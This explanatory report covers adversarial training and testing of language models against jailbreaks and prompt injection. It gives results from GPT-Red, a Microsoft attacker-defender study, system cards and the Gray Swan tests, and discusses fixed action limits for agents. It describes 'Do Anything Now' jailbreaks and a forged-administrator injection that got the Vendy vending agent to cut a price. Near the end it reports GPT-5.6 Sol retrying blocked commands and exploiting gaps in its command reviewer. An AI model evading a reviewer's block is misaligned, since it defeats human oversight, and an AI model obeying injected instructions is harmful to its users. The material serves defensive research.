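In all these tests except the one with human attacks, GPT-Red both measured GPT-5.6's robustness and had supplied the attacks used to train it. Any type of attack that GPT-Red never learned to use was therefore missing from both the training and these tests. A low success rate for GPT-Red is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's attacks in new settings, but much weaker evidence that it resists other attackers.

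### Training against one attacker and testing with others

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, trained an attacker and a defender in alternation on jailbreaks, ten steps at a time. It also mixed in harmless requests and rewarded the defender for answering them helpfully. Both models' rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps and then settled.

They then tested the defender on standard collections of attacks that neither model had produced. The table gives percentages for the original defender, which had about 7 billion weights, and for versions of it trained against a small attacker and a larger one.

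| Test | Original | With 7-billion-weight attacker | With 14-billion-weight attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeeded | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |

Training against the stronger attacker produced a more robust defender on every collection, but that defender also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell a model to act as if it had no rules, still worked about a quarter of the time. The fact that the rewards had stopped changing therefore meant only that these two models had little more to learn from each other.

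Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from a lack of variety, because their attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Two existing methods for keeping a model's outputs varied didn't help, since they affect the choice of individual words rather than strategy. AdvGame, another method that trains an attacker and a defender together, reduced the "Do Anything Now" rate to 10.3 per cent, so the weakness isn't inherent in this kind of training.

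They also found that the attacker needs a head start. If both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. The attack success rate is then low from early on, mainly because the attacker is weak. In three runs without the head start, an average of 32.1 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after training, compared with 21.8 per cent with it, though the results varied a lot between runs.

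*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Results from late 2026

OpenAI continued the outer loop with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6, and includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The table also includes Sol's failure rate on direct injections, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the jailbreak results, which OpenAI published separately. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

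| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct injections, successful attempts | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's indirect injections, successful attempts | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, success within 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI's jailbreaks for help with cyberattacks, requests not refused | 41 | 8.5 |

OpenAI's own indirect injections succeeded about 18 times less often against Astra than against Sol, while Gray Swan's success rate fell by a factor of about three. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1 per cent per attempt for Sol and 0.6 per cent for Astra, which is still only a factor of about 3.5.

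Gray Swan's test was also limited, because its 1,810 attacks were selected from competitions held earlier in 2026 rather than designed to beat Astra, and Astra ran with safeguards on. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks using attackers that could adapt over several turns of conversation and differed considerably from those in Astra's training. Astra outperformed earlier models against these attackers too, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement than any result with GPT-Red.

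Robustness can also decline from one release to the next. OpenAI's next release, in November 2026, was GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in both models and responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem found in outside testing before the release. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers made up for the model's failure to refuse. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. This doesn't show whether the correction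 extended beyond that type of request.

OpenAI doesn't say that the loop will terminate. The paper on *GPT-Red* calls robustness "far from solved" and expresses the hope that better attackers will let defences keep pace with more capable models and adversaries. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. It planned to keep the search running after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest every jailbreak others reported.

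### Two readings of the same figures

These results can be read as progress, even though the loop never terminates, because a developer who can't remove every failure can still make failures harder to find. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through. At 0.21 per cent, it would take about 330, which may be enough to discourage an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks losing an account.

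Repeated attack attempts aren't independent in practice. VentureBeat reported tests from February 2026 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have had about a 95 per cent chance of success after 15 tries, but the actual figure was only 78.6 per cent after 200. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others were almost impossible. An average success rate can therefore obscure a few scenarios in which the attacker succeeds almost at once.

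On the other reading, the loop mostly protects the model against the attackers used in the loop. OpenAI's attackers find failures, the next model learns to avoid them, and OpenAI's tests then show an improvement because they use the same or similar attackers. Someone with different methods would find the new model about as easy to break as the last one. GPT-5.1's failure against fake chains of thought fits this reading, as does the persistence of "Do Anything Now" attacks in the Microsoft study.

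Several observations could help to decide between the two:

- An independent team could train a new attacker against each finished release, on the same budget every time. As in the test for surface patches, a rising cost per success would favour the first reading and a flat one the second.
- Testers could compare in-house and outside results over many releases. If the in-house rate keeps falling much faster, the loop is probably overfitting to its attacker.
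- When somebody discovers a new kind of attack, researchers could try it on models released before the discovery. If the more recent of these resist it better, their training has carried over to something that nobody had yet thought of.

Outside evidence counts against the strongest version of the second reading. Gray Swan's attacks and the multi-turn jailbreaks both became less successful, even though they came from attackers unlike those in training. But the improvement on Gray Swan's test was much smaller than on OpenAI's own, so the in-house figures probably exaggerate the progress. The most informative of these tests would use a series of new attackers trained on equal budgets, but no such series has been published, and even that test could not reveal triggers that no tester can produce.

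### Fixed limits around the model

Developers can also stop asking the model to recognise every attack and limit what an attack can achieve. Let u be the user's request and z any text from outside, such as the emails that an agent reads. An ordinary program, which never reads z, works out from u alone a set A(u) of permitted actions and blocks all others. It follows that

actions(u, z) ⊆ A(u) for every text z

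The proof needs no assumption about the model. Even if z fully compromises the model, the model can act only through the program, and the program's list of permitted actions doesn't depend on z. A verifier therefore has to check a short program instead of billions of weights. The strongest defences in *AutoDojo* apply the same idea to the inputs of an agent's tools.

GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three against the real agent. To get the price cut, it invented details that made its message seem to come from an administrator.

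| Possible limit | What it would guarantee | What Vendy could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Only an administrator's Slack account can change a price | no customer's message can change a price | adjust prices to demand by itself |
| No price can go below what the item cost | no item sells at a loss | clear unpopular stock cheaply |
| Only the account that placed an order can cancel it | no customer can cancel another's order | cancel for someone who asks through a colleague |

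The first limit would have to take the sender's identity from Slack, because a sender can claim anything in a message. It would then stop the price cut however persuasive the message was, but Vendy could no longer do part of its job. The second still lets Vendy set prices above cost, so customers could persuade it to give up all its profit. The third takes away very little usefulness. A limit therefore reduces usefulness more when honest users often need the action it blocks.

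A tighter design prevents outside text from reaching the main agent at all. Suppose one model reads each incoming email and can report only which of four categories it belongs to and whether it is urgent. An attacker can write infinitely many emails, but the main agent can receive only eight different reports. For a given request and state of the system, developers can check how it handles each of the eight, as the verifier in the search for c checked all eleven inputs. (If the main agent is also a language model, they would have to fix its response to each report, because it might otherwise respond differently on another run.)

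The attacker can still choose which of the eight reports the main agent gets, so the agent's response to each one must be acceptable even when the report is false. The firm couldn't let a report trigger an automatic refund unless it was willing to refund anyone who asked. The agent also loses everything in the email that doesn't fit the report, such as a new delivery address or an unanticipated question.

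These guarantees limit what an agent can do, but they don't ensure that what it tells the user is true. If an agent may send messages only to its user, a malicious email can't make it message the user's files to a stranger. The email could still make the agent tell the user that a forged invoice is genuine, and the user might then pay it. The limits must also cover every way the agent can send data out of the system. An agent that can't send email but can open any web address could leak a password by including it in the address.

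Many existing safeguards around the model don't give this kind of guarantee. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, and those by GPT-6 Astra fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. The rates didn't reach zero because the policy is an instruction, and the model has to decide when it applies. A payment system that required the user's approval for every purchase would block all unapproved ones. But users would have to approve harmless purchases too, and some would start approving them without looking.

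As another safeguard, OpenAI has a second model review commands that would run outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In a test that began just after the reviewer had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, usually by trying a similar command again. In 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in how the testers had set up the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. A reviewer that is a language model can make mistakes, so it adds protection without proving what the agent can reach. A sandbox can support such a proof if its settings have no gaps.

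OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a combination of sandboxing, blocking safeguards, monitoring and training, rather than reliance on any one of them. Fixed limits suit jobs whose necessary actions someone can list in advance, but they are much harder to apply to a general assistant, which people use largely because it can act on what it reads. A coding agent, for example, may have to follow installation instructions from a file that a stranger wrote. Blocking every command the file could trigger would prevent the installation, while allowing them all would provide no protection.
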